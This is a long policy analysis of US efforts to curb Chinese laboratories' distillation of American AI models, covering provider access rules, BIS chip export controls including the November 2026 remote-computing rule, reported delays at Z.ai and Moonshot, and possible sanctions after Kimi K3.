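| Anthropic | Refuses them | Refuses them | Who owns the customer |
| OpenAI | Refuses them | Serves some | Whether OpenAI can monitor use and enforce its safeguards |
| Google | Serves them | Serves them | Whether the customer follows usage policies that ban distillation |

OpenAI defended its rule, telling the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It also said it would rather more of the world used AI shaped by democratic values than AI controlled by authoritarian governments, according to Večernji list's *Veliki propust SAD-a*, a Croatian account of the report. Google pointed out that sophisticated attackers can get around geographic limits fairly easily. This is a fair criticism of location-based rules, including Google's own, but a usage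 policy's ban on distillation is no harder to ignore.

Anthropic's rule is the strictest, but the company has struggled to enforce it. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba opened almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts months after it barred the company. In early July, Anthropic moved to close more loopholes that Chinese users had exploited.

### OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba

OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users in June and disclosed this after the Financial Times contacted it in July. OpenAI said it suspected them of distillation and had reported the activity to the US government. Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

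OpenAI's claim gives some support to Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, because the two companies keep separate records. The support is limited because OpenAI reported only a suspicion, and Anthropic's letter to senators that month may have prompted OpenAI to look more closely at Alibaba.

Both companies report that Alibaba collected answers despite their policies. But OpenAI had a simpler remedy, because it could suspend users it already knew were affiliated with Alibaba, while Anthropic first had to work out which of its many accounts belonged to the same operation. The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that a customer who buys openly is easier to watch than one who goes through a reseller. However, a customer can do both, and an openly purchased account may supply thousands of useful answers before the provider becomes suspicious.

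A provider that sells to Chinese subsidiaries has to judge how they use its model, whereas under an ownership ban it would only need to know who owns them. Ordinary use can be hard to distinguish from distillation at first, because a cloud company with thousands of programmers, for example, has legitimate reasons to send many coding questions.

The Singapore sales would be unusually easy for the government to stop, because OpenAI and Google knew whom they were serving and, as American companies, have strong reasons to obey a clear law. BIS would need a rule that names the parent companies, covers the subsidiaries they control and requires a licence for access to a model. The 1260H list names the parents but doesn't restrict sales to them. The suspended Affiliates Rule would cover subsidiaries, but only those of companies under certain other restrictions, such as the Entity List.

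### The comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in July 2026 that country-based controls have already failed in the spyware trade. In 2013 dozens of countries extended the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, to cover spyware. Some states never joined, others enforced it loosely, and spyware companies moved when one country tightened its rules.

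The Atlantic Council's study of the spyware market between 1992 and 2024 found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions at home. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The think tank sees the same pattern in Chinese groups that buy AI services through Singapore. It concludes that lists of companies and countries stay fixed while corporate structures change.

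The spyware trade is a useful but imperfect comparison, because spyware sellers move to escape their governments, whereas in the Singapore case the buyers set up abroad and the sellers stayed in California, where American law is easy to enforce. The US government therefore has more control over sales of frontier models than any single government had over spyware. The buyers were also subsidiaries of three of the best-known companies in China, so the government didn't lose track of them behind layers of shell companies.

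The Atlantic Council says the problem is that sellers don't know who is on the other end of a sale. This fits resellers and false accounts much better than it fits subsidiaries. For those cases, the Council recommends that AI companies and every reseller in the chain have a duty to find out who ultimately owns their business customers. It also wants the government to track executives and owners with ties to restricted companies, so that they can't get a clean record by using a new company name. It recommends that allied countries adopt similar rules.

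It suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule as "a good start". Even if BIS revived the rule, it would not cover Tencent's Singapore subsidiary merely because Tencent is on the Pentagon's 1260H list. BIS would have to add Tencent to the Entity List or extend the rule to 1260H companies. Either way, BIS would also have to treat a model's answers as exports.

### What an ownership rule would cost

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told the Financial Times that companies headquartered in China should not have access to advanced American models anywhere in the world. Joe Khawam also called for export controls, to stop Chinese laboratories from taking capabilities from American models without paying to develop them. American providers would lose some customers under a rule like McGuire's. Only Anthropic turns these customers away now, and they can go to Google instead. A law that bound all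 three providers would end Anthropic's disadvantage, but subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent could still use their parent companies' models.

Regulators would also have to decide what makes a company Chinese. Fortune (2026) describes Singapore as a first step abroad for firms of Chinese origin such as Manus AI. If such a firm moved its headquarters there, McGuire's test would no longer cover it, but Anthropic's still might, depending on who owned its shares.

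Ownership can be difficult to establish. Suppose Tencent owns 30% of a Singapore start-up and an investment fund owns another 25%. If Chinese investors control the fund, Chinese entities hold 55% of the start-up, and Anthropic would refuse to sell to it. If the fund's investors come from elsewhere, Anthropic could accept the start-up as a customer. A bank might spend weeks investigating who controls such a fund before making a large loan, but an AI company would have to do this for far more customers, many of whom pay very little.

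A government could limit the cost by requiring checks only on large accounts. Such checks would cover the subsidiaries in the Financial Times report, but distillers could stay below the threshold. The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. An ownership rule would therefore work best against companies that buy openly, and might push some of them towards resellers.

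A US rule based on ownership could also harm relations with Singapore. It would cut off employees there, including Singaporeans, from American models because of who owns their employer. Chinese technology groups are hiring AI researchers in Singapore and offering some with doctorates up to $273,000 a year. On 19 May 2026, less than two months before the Financial Times report, OpenAI launched a partnership with Singapore's digital ministry to support the country's national AI strategy (OpenAI, 2026).

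Singapore's government might well object, since the rule would treat companies registered under its laws as foreign, but a restriction on all of Singapore would be much worse for the country. Lutnick's June order did not distinguish between Chinese subsidiaries and Singaporean organizations such as hospitals.

### Changes since July

No general ban on these sales appears to have followed. BIS's November rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, but it does not cover finished models. BIS also put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex on the Entity List that month, though the listing may not stop an American provider from answering Apex's prompts.

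China has proposed a similar distinction. In October its government published draft export controls that would cover its most advanced models but leave access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and apps unrestricted, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If China keeps that exemption, both governments will for now generally allow foreigners to use models that they might not be allowed to obtain copies of.

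Alibaba sued the Pentagon on 23 June over its designation on the 1260H list, calling it "arbitrary and capricious", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. On 5 July the judge told the Pentagon not to apply the lobbying restriction to Alibaba while she considered the company's motion, Fortune (2026) reported.

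A month later, another judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of the drug-research company WuXi AppTec. He found that WuXi was likely to win and that all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The ruling does not decide Alibaba's case, which is before a different court and involves some different grounds. But if Congress banned AI sales to companies on the 1260H list, any company that overturned its designation would also escape the ban. A ban based on ownership would be easier to defend, because the government would have to show only who owned the customer, without proving ties to the Chinese military.

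## Chip controls and the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

If the US government cannot stop a Chinese lab from collecting a model's answers, it can try to deny the lab the computing power to train on them and run the resulting model. Export law applies more easily to chips than to answers, because chips are physical goods that someone has to ship.

### Where a distilling laboratory still needs chips

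Pre-training usually takes the most computing. Answers from a teacher model can improve the data, but the lab still has to train its own model on trillions of tokens. It can avoid this only by starting from a base model that another developer has published, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers did with Qwen, and then it depends on that developer's chips.

Distillation saves the most computing in supervised fine-tuning. Without a teacher model, a laboratory has to find good solutions itself, for example by having its own model attempt each problem many times and keeping the few attempts that work. If it buys answers from Claude instead, the American provider does that computing on its own chips, charges the price of a query, and hands over answers the laboratory can keep. The laboratory is in effect renting American computing power in very small amounts.

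Reinforcement learning is harder to outsource. A teacher model can grade the student model's attempts, but the student has to produce them. Long attempts at hard problems use a lot of compute, so the lab needs chips throughout training.

An AI lab also needs chips to run a finished model for as long as anyone uses it. Distillation helps by moving selected skills into a smaller model that costs less to run. Reuters, in The Straits Times, says distillation could undercut the chip curbs but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

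### From the 2022 controls to the H200 decision

BIS first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. It created new export classifications and extended American rules to more foreign-made products, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. A year later BIS added a limit on performance density, the computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of the restricted ones. The 2023 rule also required licences for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. Alibaba, for example, could no longer buy the chips freely through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

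Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips in overseas data centres. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China but left unclear whether this included chips that a Chinese company used remotely. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand afterwards regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers.

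The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that ByteDance used a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, and that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

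The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 without putting a new control on rented computing in its place. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

Meanwhile BIS had loosened the rules on direct sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, stayed off limits. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the conditions on H200 licences include volume caps, customer screening, controls on remote access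 and independent testing in the United States. Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and reports projected that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese AI companies.

The committee objected that the sales would help Chinese labs get through a chip shortage until China could make enough of its own. It quoted Wei Shaojun, of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

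### What the November rule requires

BIS announced its rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule took effect when it was published three days later and is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale reads this unusual credit as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

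The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to restricted customers. Restricted customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States.

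BIS set the amount at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The table gives approximate figures that National Law Review calculated.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
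| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The new limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy without a licence, though it applies to the computing a data centre provides rather than the size of a shipment. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200 chips would total about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit. The capacity of several sites is added together if they are linked, even only by software, so that they work as one.

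At the limit of 12 million TPP, a laboratory could train a model on 400 billion tokens, Lambert's highest estimate for everything in Anthropic's February disclosure, in less than five days. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take nearly six months. These are rough estimates for one pass through the data by a model that uses 50 billion parameters to process each token. They rely on a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 bits gives a peak of 750,000 trillion operations a second, of which a laboratory might achieve 40%.

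The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to pre-training and to large-scale reinforcement learning and serving, but it hardly affects training on answers a laboratory has already collected.

#### Checks, deadlines and exceptions

The rule requires a chip supplier to obtain the data centre's own records of whom it serves, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. BIS included ownership to catch companies that reorganise or spin off a unit to escape the rule. If the data centre will not or cannot provide the records, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation until the supplier resolves the doubt.

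These checks should work better for data centres than for model providers. At $7.19 an hour for each B300, a customer who rents 223 of them around the clock pays more than $1.1 million a month. A data centre has few customers of that size, so it can investigate each one. Anthropic, by contrast, says it faced thousands of much smaller accounts.

Data centres that already supply "significant" computing to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS allows no general licence exceptions and reviews applications case by case. It could approve many of them, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on decisions BIS has yet to make.

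A data centre needs no licence for computing that it provides only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption does not cover software that generates new content, so it does not apply to training or running a chatbot.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion in these countries. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. According to The Legal 500, BIS says it may punish countries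 that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. Section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese laboratory from renting a thousand H200s in Virginia from a willing American cloud company, although renting them in Japan could require a licence. The House committee had recommended closing this gap by restricting what cloud companies in the United States may provide.

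### How the rule reaches rented computing

BIS has said since 2009 that providing computing capacity is a service outside the EAR. The November rule mostly avoids contradicting that advice by regulating the chips instead. Suppose a Japanese data centre orders 1,000 H200s and the seller knows that Moonshot will rent 800 of them. The seller needs a licence to ship the chips because of how the data centre will use them, but Moonshot does not need one to access them remotely.

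This is a firmer basis than the one Lutnick had for his June order on Claude. A chip that arrives in Japan has plainly left the United States, whereas Anthropic's customers never received the model.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. If the Japanese data centre bought its H200s for local customers and later rented them to Moonshot, the rental would not involve shipping anything. BIS says that changing from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs authorisation. WilmerHale says this appears to expand BIS's authority, since it regulates a service that foreign companies provide. The firm also notes that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to do this. The rule also does not identify the prohibition that a 90-day licence would lift.

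A foreign data centre operator might have a good case, but it would be suing the agency that decides whether it can buy more American chips. Most operators will probably comply or drop their Chinese customers.

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says that exporting chips "for an entity" in China has always included exporting them to a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing. Companies that had read the rule more narrowly "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", according to the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight. National Law Review calls this a retroactive prohibition. The change is hard on companies that built data centres when renting to Chinese companies appeared to be legal, and it could discourage them from disclosing if they expect BIS to treat their reports as confessions.

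Another passage in the preamble could affect access to models. BIS says the new control also covers computing used by a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer is training AI models for a Chinese company or "providing" models to one. If "providing" includes answering prompts, the control might affect an American developer that serves Alibaba's subsidiary from a data centre in Singapore, once the computing devoted to restricted customers passed 12 million TPP. BIS may have meant only companies that train or deliver models on a Chinese group's behalf. Either way, the licence would apply to the chips, and an answer sent from a server in California would be unaffected.

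### The reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Business Times that two Chinese laboratories were in difficulty. The report said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new computing restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

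Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expected the interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Reuters attributed all these accounts to unnamed sources, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The rule can't explain much of Z.ai's delay so far, because it took effect only in the second half of the month when the company had planned to release the model. The safeguards could explain much of it, but a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters might be late for many other reasons.

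The rule could delay GLM-5.5 only if Z.ai depends, directly or through a partner, on American chips in foreign data centres. If it does, being on the Entity List has not stopped it from using them.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same week. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design makes it perform as well as models three or four times the size. The report includes no independent test of that claim. If it is true, a shortage of computing power would set Z.ai back less than the delay to its flagship suggests.

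Moonshot's estimate describes the worst case, since a data centre can still apply for a licence or provide less than 12 million TPP without one. Moonshot's managers may also have reason to stress the harm if they hope that BIS will grant exemptions. The estimate still gives an idea of scale. If Moonshot released a model once a year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If nothing else changed, the company would fall about three months further behind on average, compared with a present American lead that Chhabra put at six to nine months.

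Early signs suggest that data centres expect to lose Chinese customers. The Business Times reported that operators in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 chip had fallen by 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 an hour. A fall of that size could have other causes.

### Smuggled chips and Huawei's chips

Chinese laboratories can also get computing power from smuggled chips. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting restricted AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars through a company called ALX Solutions. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the alleged scheme sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. The licence requirement for those two countries should make that route harder. But BIS has also made smuggled chips more valuable by restricting legal rentals.

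Shortly before the rule came out, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. A US official had earlier said the same of DeepSeek and said the chips were smuggled. Even if correct, DePue's claim would not prove smuggling, because a lab could have rented Blackwell chips abroad. This matters because the rule can do a lot about rented chips but little about those already hidden in China.

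Huawei is the main domestic alternative. The House committee says Huawei's leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, is generally considered comparable to Nvidia's older H100, and that US officials estimated Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At that rate, Huawei would need at least two years to make as many chips as the 400,000 H200s that might reach China under the January policy. The estimate is a year old, and Huawei may be making more. Its output has depended partly on foreign factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly 3 million components for a Chinese design company that diverted them to Huawei. The November rule tightens the checks that such factories must make.

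According to the committee, Chinese companies have trained their most advanced models on American chips abroad and used domestic chips largely for less demanding work, such as running finished models. If so, laboratories could keep serving users on Huawei's chips even if controls delayed their next large training run. Most Chinese developers also use Nvidia's programming tools, and moving to a dozen domestic chipmakers with incompatible software would take time. Tighter controls give them more reason to switch, and Nvidia might not win them back.

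### The cost to American companies

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until recently, has argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. Restrictions cost Nvidia little while demand exceeds supply, because it can sell the same chips to other customers, but they would cost it more if supply caught up. The House committee makes a related argument against the H200 sales, which it says use scarce memory and factory capacity that American customers need.

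The controls burden other companies immediately. Suppliers have to collect customer records from foreign data centres, even those with no Chinese customers. Holland & Knight expect the new factory checks to disrupt chip designers in Israel at once, since these designers cannot qualify as "authorized" without prior BIS approval.

The January and November decisions are also hard to reconcile. BIS will consider allowing the sale of H200s to a company in Hangzhou, which would own them permanently. But it now restricts the same company from renting them in Japan, where the data centre could end the contract if Washington demanded it. If the aim is to keep control over Chinese computing, renting seems safer than selling. The best defence of the two decisions is that Chinese companies could otherwise rent Blackwells, which BIS does not allow them to buy, but the rule also applies to rented H200s.

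### Whether scarcity encourages distillation

Chip controls may make distillation more attractive. A lab that is short of chips is less able to generate its own training examples, so it has more reason to buy them from an American provider. Reuters describes Chinese developers doing this partly to offset the controls.

The controls also limit what a laboratory can do with the answers, but that limit takes effect slowly. Moonshot already has a capable base model, and fine-tuning it on new answers would stay below the November threshold. The rule could therefore increase demand for answers from American models in the first year or two, and the laboratories would fall behind only when their base models became outdated.

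The strength of that incentive depends on whether the answers are still easy to get. If the anonymous account of Z.ai is correct, the company lost some of its access to answers from American models and then faced losing rented American chips too, so it could not easily use one to make up for the other.

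## The threat of sanctions after Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, four months before BIS restricted the overseas computing that the company rents. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model yet, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. On several benchmarks, including coding tests, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cost several times less to use than its American competitors. Within days, a shortage of computing power forced Moonshot to stop registering new users.

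American technology shares fell, as they had after DeepSeek released R1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them", according to PetaPixel's *The US is Concerned Over ‘IP Theft’ by Chinese AI Labs* (2026). In a post on X that week, he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms carry out covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft, but he did not specify when distillation becomes theft.

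### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Fable to help develop K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and switched rapidly between ways of accessing them to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Kratsios also accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, part of the restricted Blackwell family, and of using similar hardware in Thailand.

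Officials avoided condemning distillation in general. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open AI development, and Bessent said the administration supported open-source models. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration treats small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and industrial-scale distillation as theft if it involves fraudulent accounts, evasive access or broken terms of service.

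American companies disagree about whether breaking a provider's terms is serious. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote earlier that month that it was "ironic" for developers to claim fair use of public data and then restrict distillation of their own models. Elon Musk has said his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok, according to Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian account of TechCrunch's reporting. If distillation counted as theft simply because it broke the terms, the government would have to explain why it was threatening only Chinese companies. Its better argument is that the Chinese campaigns were large and relied on false identities.

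### The evidence and Moonshot's reply

Kratsios published no evidence. Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but the Treasury did not explain what he meant. In AI, a watermark is usually a subtle statistical pattern that a developer puts into a model's answers so it can recognise them later. Finding one in K3's answers would be good evidence that Moonshot had trained on American output, even without account records. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which developer had added the pattern and how strongly it appeared.

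Some evidence was public. Users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude, but does not show how Moonshot got the text or which version of Claude wrote it. Some of it could have come from conversations that Claude users posted online, although a model that got Claude's text only this way would probably make the mistake less often.

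Moonshot's supporters replied that there had not been enough time. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who noted that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he joked. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told TechCrunch that nobody could generate that much data, train a model on it and release it within two weeks.

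Both overlook Fable's first release. Anthropic made the model public on 9 June and switched it off on 12 June after Commerce's order. Counting those days, Moonshot could have used it for about 17 days before K3 came out. At the rate Anthropic alleged for Alibaba, about 640,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected almost 11 million exchanges. By Lambert's averages, that would be roughly 100 billion to 270 billion tokens.

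Fine-tuning a model on that much text could take days on a large cluster, but pre-training a model of K3's size would take far longer. The dates therefore make it very unlikely that K3 was built from Fable, but Moonshot could have used Fable's answers or grades late in training. Kratsios's claim that Fable helped is consistent with the dates, but the public evidence does not show that it is true.

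Lambert also doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. He said models near the frontier increasingly depend on reinforcement learning, which takes enormous computing power. Neither his argument nor Hancock's rules out the possibility that K3 benefited from older Claude models. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling those models. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

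Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its architecture, not distillation. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian credited China's progress to "self-reliance" and objected to "politicizing and instrumentalizing" trade and technology (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). Several AI experts called the distillation accusation political or reckless, and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That weakens a copyright infringement claim but not a complaint about false accounts.

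The case against Moonshot grew stronger later in the year. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, more than four times the total in its February and June disclosures, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Moonshot. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. In November The Business Times reported that safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot's development, which suggests that the company had made significant use of answers from American models. None of this establishes that Fable in particular contributed to K3.

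### What followed the threat

By late November, the Treasury had apparently not sanctioned Moonshot or any other laboratory for distillation, and the July talks in Chengdu had produced no commitment. Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against actual theft, but this conceded little because the two governments disagree about whether distillation is theft.

The United States did impose sanctions over AI trade secrets in October, but in a case of ordinary theft. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The act requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* of 2 November 2026, the government had used the act only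 once before, and never against a Chinese company.

Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google material to a personal account and founded a company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

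Moonshot's case would be much harder to fit into the act. Ding took documents that Google had kept secret, and a jury had already found that they contained trade secrets, whereas an American developer sells its model's answers to millions of people. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically collected outputs can be trade secrets. It expects sanctions under the act to largely duplicate what the president could do under IEEPA, which would provide a firmer legal basis.

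The October sanctions were also fairly mild. Americans may not invest in the five companies or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Treasury put them on a list of companies that face selected restrictions rather than full blocking. The same restrictions on Moonshot would cut it off from American investors but would not prohibit Anthropic or OpenAI from selling it a subscription.

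The act may be more useful against a laboratory's backers. One of the five companies, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and the other three are linked to MiraclePlus. If the government could show that distillation was trade-secret theft, investors who knowingly profited from it might be at risk too.

### A ladder of sanctions

Joe Khawam's plan has three phases, beginning with Entity List designations for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In the second, the president would declare a national emergency under IEEPA over the foreign misappropriation of American frontier AI. The third would impose full blocking on any laboratory that had not changed its conduct.

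Khawam considered using the existing sanctions programme for cyberattacks, which covers some thefts carried out by computer for commercial gain and might cover distillation. He prefers a new order because it would make clearer to Beijing what conduct the United States objects to, and because it could include milder measures than blocking, the only measure available under the cyber programme.

In June, CNAS adapted this series of escalating sanctions. Its version starts with the intermediaries and extends the ban on services to include the service that matters most for distillation.

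| Measure | Khawam | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The laboratories | Resellers and foreign routing services |
| Ban on services to the laboratories | Renting out computing for AI training | Renting out computing and answering prompts |
| First blocking sanctions | Executives, researchers and engineers involved in the campaigns, and reseller operators | Reseller operators |
| Full blocking of the laboratories | If they do not change their conduct | If they do not stop distilling |
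| Foreign companies that help them | Sanctions on cloud companies, data-centre operators and people who divert chips | Pressure through banks and other firms that avoid blocked parties |

Khawam's ban on services would stop American cloud companies from renting computing power to a listed laboratory, but American model providers such as Anthropic would not have to refuse the laboratory's prompts until the president moved to full blocking. CNAS's version would let the government forbid providers from answering earlier, without restricting the laboratory's bank accounts or its sales to Americans.

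Khawam's second phase also includes the Pentagon's Section 1260H list and a Treasury list that restricts American investment in companies tied to China's military or surveillance industries. Neither list would stop a laboratory from buying answers, but he expects them to make it harder for it to present itself as purely commercial, which could deter investors and universities in other countries.

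### What sanctions cover that export controls may not

Sanctions avoid the dispute over whether a person who uses Claude receives an export, because IEEPA covers transactions, including services, in which a foreigner has an interest. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot and a Moonshot engineer opened a Claude account in the company's name, Anthropic would have to refuse, whether or not Claude's answers counted as technology. In 2024, the Treasury used IEEPA to impose a narrower ban on online services, barring Americans from supplying certain cloud-based business and design software to anyone in Russia.

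Blocking also covers purchases from the sanctioned company. An American company could no longer pay to use Kimi on Moonshot's servers, which an Entity List designation would generally still allow.

Blocking Moonshot would also block any company of which it owned at least half. This rule is in force, unlike BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule. If Moonshot set up a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore the day after the Treasury blocked it, Americans could not deal with the subsidiary either. They could still deal with a company in which Moonshot held 49%, unless other blocked owners held at least another 1%.

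CNAS is less consistent about how far IEEPA reaches. It says an emergency order would overcome the Entity List's limits by giving "immediate and independent authority" to prohibit Americans from providing answers to designated foreigners. But later in the same report it says that, without the Remote Access Security Act, IEEPA designations "could not fully prohibit U.S. model hosts from processing API requests", and it does not explain the difference.

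The two statements can be partly reconciled. CNAS notes that an IEEPA order would bind only Americans and people on American territory, while the act would cover remote use of American-controlled hardware anywhere. A foreign company running an American model in Malaysia might therefore escape the order. This does not explain why an American host would escape it, so the first statement is more convincing for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. An exemption in IEEPA that CNAS does not discuss raises a larger legal doubt about their models' answers.

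### The exemption for informational materials

Congress wrote the Berman Amendment (50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3)) to protect the exchange of books, films, news and art with countries under sanctions. It exempts imports and exports of information and informational materials, whether paid or free, "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

In 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked the first Trump administration's ban on new TikTok downloads, finding that it probably violated IEEPA's exemptions for informational materials and personal communications. A provider or customer who challenged a ban on Claude's answers could argue that text sent over the internet is even more clearly information than a video app is.

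The Treasury can reasonably reply that its sanctions regulations generally limit the exemption to materials that are complete when the transaction takes place. An American may therefore sell a finished book to a blocked customer but may not write one to order. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted that limit when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied software to Iranian companies. Claude's answer to a new prompt does not exist until the customer asks for it. When DeepSeek has Claude grade thousands of solutions, the transaction looks even more like a commissioned service.

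Khawam's narrower ban, on renting out computing, would be easier to defend in court than CNAS's, because a data centre that rents chips to Moonshot is not selling it information. However, it would do less to prevent distillation.

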